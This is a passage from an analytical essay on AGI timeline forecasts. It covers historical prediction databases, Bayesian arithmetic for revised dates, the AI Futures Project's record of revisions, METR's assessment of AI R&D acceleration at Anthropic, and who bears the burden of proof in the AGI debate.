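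To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the median answer for a group of experts. If a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, he used that year. If the prediction was for AI somewhat weaker or stronger than human level, he used its date unchanged. He also marked each predictor as an expert or a non-expert.

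Expert predictions were commonly fifty years apart. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that experts showed no sign of forecasting AGI better than anyone else.

One cynical explanation for the clustering is that a date about twenty years away makes the predictor's work seem important but won't embarrass them during their career. The figures support this only weakly, since two thirds of the experts chose an earlier or later date. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge this weakness when they report the figures, but their conclusion is more emphatic. The similarity between experts and non-experts is also hard to interpret, because the non-experts may have read the experts' predictions.

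Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason to distrust the experts, which was that nobody gets repeated practice and quick feedback at predicting AGI. Psychologists have found that expertise is most reliable where people do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as chess players do. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can estimate how long hard work will take much better than how long it will take someone to have a new idea. Their example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when they wrote.

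They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict marvellous technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. One might expect this pattern if AGI forecasts expressed a longing for salvation, as Heaven suggests. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

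*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people chose dates to suit their own lifespans, older people should predict much shorter waits. The law began with Pattie Maes of MIT, who looked at predictions about copying minds into computers and reportedly found that each predictor's date matched their seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data. Such a pattern may hold for mind uploading, which would directly save the predictor's life, without holding for AGI.

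### What later analyses changed

AI Impacts corrected the database and recorded the earliest date by which each prediction implied that AI was more likely than not. Armstrong had looked for a central estimate instead. The AI Impacts method gives a median date of 2037. The two methods differ on phrases such as "within about 100 years", which Armstrong's rule could turn into a prediction of fifty years.

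AI Impacts (2015) also separated people working on AGI from other AI researchers. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for the AGI group and 2051 for the others, a gap that had been hidden by grouping everyone with technical knowledge together. The gap does not show which group was better informed, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to choose it as a career.

Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions of human-level AI were probably as bad as failed ones because the two sets looked alike. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that predictions with short timelines fail first, which distorts the comparison.

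Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, though only a third of all nine predictions are. If people had always made the same kinds of prediction, the failed ones should tend to have shorter timelines than the whole collection. They didn't, so the similarity that worried Armstrong and Sotala is a sign that newer predictions differed from older ones.

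AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Only the six predictions from before 1980 stood out, because all of them were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about 1.6% of the time, or (½)⁶.

People who keep saying "about thirty years" as the decades pass may not be paying attention to what happens in AI, but repeating the same forecast can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing to change that figure, should always give a median arrival date about 23 years away.

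### Whose predictions get recorded

Lists of predictions contain too many early dates, for reasons that have little to do with how experts in general think. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several:

- A person who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than a person who expects it in a hundred.
- If ten people write about life in 2050, those who expect AI by then will mention it. The others will probably leave it out, and nobody will record that they made a prediction.
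- Collectors count the claim that AI will arrive and ignore its denial. An early version of the database recorded the 2029 bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but did not count Kapor, who took the other side.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that these biases make the median prediction less than a decade too early. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that selection explains only part of the early optimism.

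The predictors also tended to know each other. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A collection drawn from other groups might show quite a different record.

Collections of failed predictions have an even stronger bias. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions classifies each entry as either falsified or open, so it cannot record successes, however well forecasters did. It also mixes AGI predictions with narrower ones, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The narrower forecasts are some evidence of optimism in the field, but they shouldn't be counted as failed AGI predictions.

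Even its deadlines need checking. It counts a prediction by the writer Vernor Vinge as having failed in 2023, because he wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. But in the same essay he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, so the outer limit he gave has not yet passed.

### What past failures say about present forecasts

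Anything that people start predicting too early will have a run of failed predictions before it first happens. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, and none appeared. Darrach wrote in 1970 that chess programs would probably beat the masters in four or five years, which was also wrong. In 1996, a sceptic could have pointed to nearly thirty years of failed predictions, but IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the following year. Past failures alone were a bad reason to dismiss new predictions about chess, and the same is true of AGI.

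The failures do count against whoever made the predictions and the methods they used. Suppose, with invented figures, that an optimistic method gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in any twenty-year period and a cautious one gives it 10%. In 1960 an onlooker trusts both equally. By 2020 three periods have passed without AGI, an outcome to which the optimistic method gave a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the cautious one 0.9³, or 73%. The onlooker's trust in the optimistic method should fall to

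0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729) = 15%.

The onlooker's estimate of the chance of AGI within the next twenty years was 30% in 1960, the average of the two methods, and is now about 16%. Sixty years without AGI have roughly halved the estimate, which is a large drop but far from proof that AGI won't come.

The strength of the evidence from failed predictions depends on how many separate periods have passed and how much probability each method gave to AGI arriving in them, not on the number of predictions. If a hundred people had predicted AGI by 1985, all hundred would have failed together, because they were predicting the same event.

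The onlooker has also ignored everything researchers have learned about AI since 1960, when no program could play decent chess. Forecasters today can measure systems that do a good deal of skilled work. The early failures give little reason to doubt those measurements, but more reason to doubt the dates forecasters derive from them. Moravec projected computing power accurately but misjudged what it would take to turn that power into intelligence. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons to a threshold take a similar risk, because nobody has tested their thresholds either.

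Armstrong and Sotala recommended attaching much more uncertainty to any AGI timeline. This advice does not favour only the sceptics, because a forecaster who was sure of 2045 would have to give some probability to earlier dates as well as later ones.

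## When a predicted date slips, is the new date an excuse or a correction?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman had likened it to an expert with a PhD in any subject, but many users found it only slightly better than what they already had, and some wanted the previous model back. Believers in AGI then predicted later dates, which Heaven regards as excuses because changing the date let them keep believing.

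The complaint has some force. A forecaster who always has a new date ready never has to admit that the idea was wrong, and the public can't check a date five years away until then. At least one prominent revision fits Heaven's timing. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, according to AI Futures Project, although at the time he mentioned a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, not GPT-5.

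GPT-5 was less of a setback than its reception suggests. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, up from about one hour for the best model in March, so horizons were still doubling every four or five months. A forecaster who relied on that trend had little reason to change a date because of GPT-5, but one who had expected a sudden leap had good reason to. Readers therefore need to know what a forecaster expected beforehand to tell an excuse from a correction.

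### How theories survive failed predictions

Scientists rarely abandon a theory because one prediction fails, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were right not to. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

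Astronomers made the same kind of change twice in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier proposed a second unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed a sighting, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

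For someone who expects AGI soon, the hard core might be that AI will match people within a few decades. The protective belt would then contain the assumptions that produce a date, such as how fast algorithms improve. By Lakatos's standard, a forecaster could keep the core after GPT-5 and change the belt, provided that the change predicted something. For example, a forecaster might have decided that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and that progress would now come mainly from training on problems with checkable answers. That view could have turned out wrong within a year, whereas a forecast that AGI would just take a bit longer could not be wrong until the new date.

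Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, since it can recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard therefore gives no way to decide when to give up. It can be used to show that forecasters have been making excuses, but not to set a limit on how many to accept.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such excuses. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and questioned those whose forecasts had failed. Some said the conditions they had attached to the forecast had not been met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said they had nearly been right, or that only the timing was wrong and the event would still happen. An expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada by a certain year could use any of these defences.

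Tetlock allowed that the defences might be true. Simon and Newell's chess prediction, for example, did come true, thirty years late. He was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had come true seldom said that they had nearly been wrong. He had also asked some experts in advance how likely each outcome would be if their own theory was correct, and how likely if a rival theory was. By Bayes' theorem, those answers determine how far each outcome should change the expert's mind. Many of the experts who turned out wrong changed their minds much less than their own answers required.

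For *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and their assistants joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. She said flying saucers would rescue the faithful. According to the book, when neither flood nor saucers came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and possessions could ease it by persuading others that they had been right.

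Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) challenged this account using newly unsealed papers from the study. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the date and broke up soon after it, and that Martin herself recanted. The researchers had also interfered a great deal. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had brought about the climax of the story. Kelly argues that the psychologists knew their central claims were false.

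Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden had already failed to find the same behaviour in 1962, when they reported on a religious group that spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear disaster. The members kept their faith when they came out, but they did not try to convert anybody. People sometimes cling to a failed belief, as the members of People Unlimited did when their supposedly immortal friends died. But Martin's followers are poor evidence that people usually react to failure by believing harder, so critics can't assume that a forecaster who announces a new date is reacting that way.

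### The arithmetic of a receding date

A predicted date can recede every year without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not arrived already, has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. This chance is called the yearly hazard. The probability that *n* years go by without AGI is 0.95ⁿ, and the median is the point at which this falls to one half:

n = log 0.5 / log 0.95 = 13.5 years.

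At the start of 2027, the forecaster's median date for AGI is the middle of 2040. If AGI still has not arrived ten years later, the median is the middle of 2050, which is again 13.5 years away. Radioactive atoms follow the same pattern, since one that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than one of the same kind that formed this morning.

This defence works only for a forecaster who is certain of the 5%. Most people are unsure how high the hazard is, and each year without AGI should make them think it is lower. Suppose a second forecaster is evenly split between a fast view, on which the hazard is 50% a year, and a slow view, on which it is 2%. The fast view gave three years without AGI a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The slow view gave it 0.98³, or 94%. After three such years, trust in the fast view should fall to

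0.125 / (0.125 + 0.941) = 12%.

The forecaster's dates change as follows.

| Years passed without AGI | Trust in the fast view | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median wait from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% | 4 years |
| 1 | 34% | 18% | 14 years |
| 2 | 21% | 12% | 23 years |
| 3 | 12% | 8% | 28 years |

The forecaster first expected AGI in about four years and, three years later, expects to wait another 28. The new date follows exactly from the forecaster's opening figures, though a newspaper might call it a humiliating retreat. Saying after three years that AGI was still about four years away would be more suspicious, because it would mean trusting the fast view as much as before.

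Other evidence can justify a smaller cut in trust. If, during those three years, AI passed tests that it was eight times as likely to pass on the fast view as on the slow one, the forecaster could go back to trusting the two views about equally. But the forecaster has to name those tests and should preferably have chosen them beforehand. Without such evidence, a forecaster who starts with these figures and keeps more than about 12% trust in the fast view is making excuses.

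### Why honest revisions are hard to predict

Outsiders rarely know a forecaster's initial figures in this much detail, but they can look at the direction of the revisions. A forecaster who knows that next month's estimate will be lower should lower today's. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

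For example, suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. They think there is a 25% chance that the coming year's results will be good enough to raise this to 70%. Otherwise they will lower it to 30%. The average is

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

The forecaster will probably revise downward, but an upward revision would be three times as large, so nobody can say in advance that the revisions will be downward on average. If a forecaster's probabilities fall slightly every year, with no large rises, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to evidence against the prediction. Someone whose estimate shoots up after every impressive product and sinks back a few months later is overreacting, and those revisions are equally predictable.

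This test applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. It doesn't apply directly to medians, because the 5% forecaster's median predictably moves later for as long as AGI fails to arrive. At the start of 2027, that forecaster gives AGI an 18.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. After a year without AGI, the probability will be 14.3%. But there is also a 5% chance that AGI will arrive during the year, which would raise the probability to 100%, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 18.5%. A few later dates in a row are therefore weak evidence of excuses, while a long run of earlier dates is harder to explain, since each year without AGI should move the median later.

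### The AI Futures Project's record

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have an unusually long public record of revisions. The medians below are for AGI, which they now define as AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts made up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project, and later ones come from the group's quarterly updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
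|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

When Heaven published his article in October 2025, both men were moving their dates later, but in the years before that they had mostly moved them earlier. Lifland did so five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting two revisions in 2024 that the table leaves out. If the direction were random, five moves in a row would go the same way about one time in sixteen. Most likely, he had been too sceptical and kept correcting himself by too little. In 2021 he had discounted early dates because he thought people interested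 in AI safety were biased towards them. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

Kokotajlo's early forecast was even further from his current one, with a median of roughly 2070 in 2018. That median is inferred from his answer to a Metaculus question, where he gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, so it may be well off. But his predicted date has clearly moved earlier overall.

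The later dates of 2025 were real concessions. Kokotajlo's median was about three years away in April 2025 and about five years away in January 2026. The wait would have stayed the same if he had only been moving the date back as time passed. He had moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him that much work would remain after AI succeeded on tests. By November he thought that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland attributed his own July revision to corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down.

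In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of *AI 2027* distinguishing their most likely year from their medians. Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, which suggests that they didn't invent the distinction after progress had disappointed them. They were at fault, though, for waiting seven months to put it where every reader would see it.

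Some newspapers then made the change in the forecast look larger than it was. According to AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* confused the mode with other figures and attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, when those dates came from Lifland's settings. The two men's medians for AGI were about four years apart at the time.

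In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, now their milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as a main reason, along with the sudden popularity of AI coding tools. Nine months after its release, Claude Code was bringing Anthropic more than $2.5 billion a year. At the 65% pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in February, the automated coder would arrive in 2028.

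Most of these reasons were measurements that could have gone the other way. The exception was that Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for the automated coder because a new Claude model had impressed him. A forecaster could just as easily raise a threshold because of an impression, and outsiders can't tell which impressions should count.

In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again, and in November it moved them much earlier. The forecasters had been pushing their dates back until January 2026, but the next three updates all moved them earlier, which doesn't fit the charge that they only ever postpone. The dates have still moved in one direction for long stretches, which suggests that the forecasters react to news too slowly. The size of the swings is also a reason not to take any of the dates too literally, since a median that can move by a year and a half because of one winter's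 products isn't accurate to the nearest month.

The milestones changed too. The group forecast a "superhuman coder" in April 2025, an automated coder from December 2025, and mainly a superhuman AI researcher in November 2026. The researcher milestone is harder than the automated coder because research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, so the latest change did not hide a miss by switching to an easier milestone. A fair comparison of dates must also use the same milestone. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and all his coauthors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues report.

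### METR's report on Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was an investigation inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

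The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave 1.9, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

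METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year.

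Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to list what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It admitted that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

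Of all the revisions, this one comes closest to Heaven's complaint that believers in AGI appeal to hidden knowledge. The forecasters changed their dates because of a report whose best evidence they had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that its rate did not lastingly change. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

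But METR is a more credible source than a company advertising its own product. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Investigators who find more than they expected are less likely to have been looking for confirmation. The secrecy will also matter less over time, because if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, customers should be able to see the difference in the models it releases in 2027.

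The AI Futures Project's own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures implied. In response, Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

This procedure is a correct use of Bayes' theorem if the model's rare futures are realistic. But nobody had much reason to examine those futures before November, and whatever made the model go wrong may have distorted them too. The predicted date also depended on what else the futures had to match. When the forecasters required AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because progress accelerated more gradually in most of the futures that matched. The forecasters also used several simpler extrapolations,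 such as one from Anthropic's graph of how much research it had automated, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues changed the date without reaching a firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. In Lakatos's terms, they did not know which part of the protective belt had failed. That is a weakness, since a forecaster who cannot locate an error may well repeat it. But an excuse would protect them from being proved wrong, whereas after this revision they could be proved wrong in about thirteen months instead of several years.

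### Forecasters who moved later, or moved less

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original *AI 2027* timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders in 2032. Its forecasters thought that research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow the leading companies. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards this position, but Kokotajlo and Lifland later moved away from it. In April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* moved the company's date by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

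FutureSearch looks steadier partly because it published fewer revisions, and its reasons for this one varied in strength. One was how closely events resembled the scenario, including a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but a political quarrel is poor evidence about how soon AI will write software better than the best engineers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to only about forty organisations, was better evidence because it found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

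Other people changed their minds much more abruptly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how, in about three months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He had watched AI succeed in fields where computers can check the answers, especially mathematics, and concluded that AI research would go the same way. He also cited METR's report. His new date was earlier, so it can't be an excuse for a missed prediction, but such a large change in three months still needs strong evidence. Success in mathematics would justify it only if AI research resembles mathematics in the relevant ways, and many research questions have no answer that a computer can check.

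Mowshowitz thinks people who revised their forecasts a lot in November should have done so months earlier. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this kind of acceleration, and Anthropic had put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before. This applies the test of predictable revisions to people who had been too cautious. If they could guess what the report would conclude, they should have taken most of it into account before reading it.

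People who waited for METR's confirmation before changing their forecasts had some excuse, because a company's claims about its own progress are weak evidence. The confirmation made those claims more credible, so even someone who had thought it 70% likely should have changed their forecast a little when it came. But the large changes across the field suggest that many people had given the companies' statements almost no weight.

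People who study AI progress for a living also underestimate it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software "much too conservative". That judgement may have been hasty. The new estimate's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, close to Cotra's original prediction.

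Other forecasters saw the same news and still predicted much later dates. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

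If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project will presumably publish a later date. Suppose a reader initially trusts two views equally, one giving the milestone a 60% chance of arriving that year and the other 10%. After a miss, trust in the first view should fall from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90), or 31%. If the forecasters merely replace 2027 with 2028, as confidently as before and with no new evidence that offsets the miss, critics will be right to call the new date an excuse.

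Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount, which could provide an excuse. The condition is reasonable, because a forecast of what is technically possible should not fail when governments impose a pause. But the forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown, and a partial one is quite possible. Unless they say beforehand how much of a slowdown would count, they could later claim that the forecast's conditions had not held, the first of Tetlock's defences, and nobody could show that they were wrong.

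## Must people who doubt AGI give a reason?

Forecasters who predict AGI should say in advance what would show they were wrong, and it seems fair to ask something similar of people who reject the forecast. According to MIT Technology Review, when Heaven suggested that AGI sounded like an article of faith, David Krueger called this "completely backwards" because he thinks the sceptics are the ones relying on faith.

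Ben Goertzel likened today's doubters to the pundits who dismissed flight and electrical power. He also said of the idea that language models could become AGI that "you can't prove it's not true". Heaven seizes on this remark ("And there it is") and soon afterwards compares AGI forecasters to numerologists.

In context, the remark does not support Heaven's point. Goertzel had just said he was a little surprised that people who understand how language models work think the models could reach human level. He was conceding that he could not rule out a view he disagreed with. He did not treat the lack of a disproof as evidence for that view, which would have been a mistake.

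### Four kinds of doubt

People who say they don't believe in AGI may mean quite different things, and the reasons they owe depend on which they mean.

| Position | What its holder must show |
|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | A barrier that no future method could get round |
| AGI is possible, but not with current methods | A shortcoming in those methods that more computing, data or training will not fix |
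| AGI is possible, but not soon | An estimate of how much work remains and how fast it is going |
| There is no good evidence either way | Faults in the evidence that other people offer |

Only someone who thinks AGI is impossible needs to find a barrier to it. Doubting current methods is a more modest position, and people can hold it while still expecting AGI, as Goertzel does. It doesn't imply that AGI is far away, because researchers might find a better method quickly. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, and within seven years language models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who concludes that AGI is decades away because language models are a dead end also needs to argue that finding a replacement will take that long.

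Shannon Vallor is closest to the last position. "We really don't have any evidence for it," she told Heaven, referring to the idea that AGI is inevitable and just around the corner. Someone who suspends judgement doesn't have to make a case of their own, but they do have to answer the other side's. The growth in time horizons may be weak evidence, but it would be more likely if AGI were close than if it were not, so it is too strong to say there is no evidence.

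A person who has suspended judgement also cannot reassure anyone. "There is no good evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030" easily turns into "AGI won't arrive by 2030", which is a forecast and needs support like any other.

Heaven mostly attacks the believers' evidence, but near the end he also gives a reason to doubt AGI. He says intelligence is not a quantity that one can keep increasing, since people who are brilliant in one area are often hopeless in another. This may be a good objection to some ideas about superintelligence, but it has less force against AGI, because AGI has to match people, and a machine could do that while being as uneven as they are.

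### Who has the burden of proof?

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, argue that it doesn't automatically fall on whoever makes the positive claim, as people often assume, because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "AGI will exist by 2030" means the same as "It is not the case that AI will remain below human level until 2031". Sometimes the burden falls on the person who denies something. Historians no longer have to prove that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps, so anyone who disputes it must produce evidence.

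According to Pigliucci and Boudry, the burden of proof falls on whichever claim is less plausible given what people already know, and the best guide to plausibility is agreement among the relevant experts. Astronomers overwhelmingly think it very unlikely that aliens have crossed the vast distances to Earth. So a sceptic can doubt that a spaceship made a crop circle without having to identify the hoaxer, and anyone who says a spaceship did make it has to supply the proof.

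This rule works well for UFOs but gives no clear answer for AGI, because the experts disagree. Holden Karnofsky says in his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* that no established field of experts even studies the question. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that when experts are silent, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes a new or interesting claim. That would place it on someone who predicts AGI in 2028. But after several years of rapid progress, a prediction that AI is about to stall is also an interesting claim.

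Pigliucci and Boudry also describe a prudential burden of proof, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. People set smoke alarms to go off too easily because a false alarm does much less harm than a fire. Suppose that preparing for AGI means a loss of 2 units, and being caught unprepared means a loss of 100. A government that gives AGI a 5% chance faces an expected loss of 5 if it does nothing, so it should prepare. At 1% the expected loss is 1, so it should not. Krueger would put the loss from being unprepared far above 100, while Christopher Symons, an AI scientist who told Heaven that the pursuit of AGI was "a huge missed opportunity", would probably put the loss from a false alarm above 2. A large enough loss can justify preparing for AGI even if it is improbable, but the size of the loss is not evidence that AGI is coming.

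### Arguments from ignorance

John Locke named the argument from ignorance in 1690. A debater makes it by telling an opponent to accept a proof "or to assign a better". Locke objected that not knowing a better proof doesn't make the first one right. *Argument From Ignorance*, an entry by the French research laboratory ICAR, adds Leibniz's view that the argument is acceptable where it is reasonable to hold an opinion until somebody proves the contrary. Courts do this when they presume that a defendant is innocent.

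Today the name usually refers to a cruder argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes the scholar Richard Gaskins's formula for it: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". The flaw is that the other side can use the same argument. In an example from *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), one person argues that God exists because nobody has proved otherwise, and an opponent argues that God does not exist because nobody has proved that he does.

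Both sides of the AGI debate can make this mistake.

- **Believers:** "Nobody has found a reason why AGI can't arrive by 2030, so it will."
- **Sceptics:** "Nobody has shown that AGI will arrive by 2030, so it won't."

Krueger says there is no obvious reason AGI won't come. That is a sensible reply to someone who calls AGI impossible, but it would be the believers' fallacy if he offered it as proof of his five-year estimate. Vallor would commit the sceptics' version only if she concluded that AGI is not coming because there is no evidence that it is.

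A lack of evidence can still be a good reason to doubt something. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples of such arguments are weak rather than unsound. The strength of such an argument depends largely on how likely the missing evidence would be if the claim were true. Pigliucci and Boudry contrast fossils with flying saucers. Few animals become fossils, so we would expect gaps in the record even if evolution happened. But if large spacecraft had been landing for decades, someone should have filmed one clearly by now.

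In 2025 some sceptics argued that language models could not be close to general intelligence, because they had read nearly everything and had not made one important discovery. This was a fair argument, since one would expect a system with an expert's abilities and so much knowledge to discover something. But by late 2026 AI had solved several well-known open problems in mathematics, and a sceptic who gave great weight to the missing discoveries in 2025 should give some weight to these.

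### From burdens to probabilities

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a decision. In an ordinary discussion, people are often just trying to make a claim seem more or less likely, and it need not matter whether anyone's confidence passes a threshold. A good objection that lowers someone's estimate of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 25% has succeeded, even though nobody has proved anything.

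Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, restates the burden of proof as a prior, the probability someone would give a claim before looking at the detailed evidence. Most people who hear that a new company will be the next Google think of the many start-ups that didn't become that successful, and start with a very low probability. The founder then has to explain what makes this company different.

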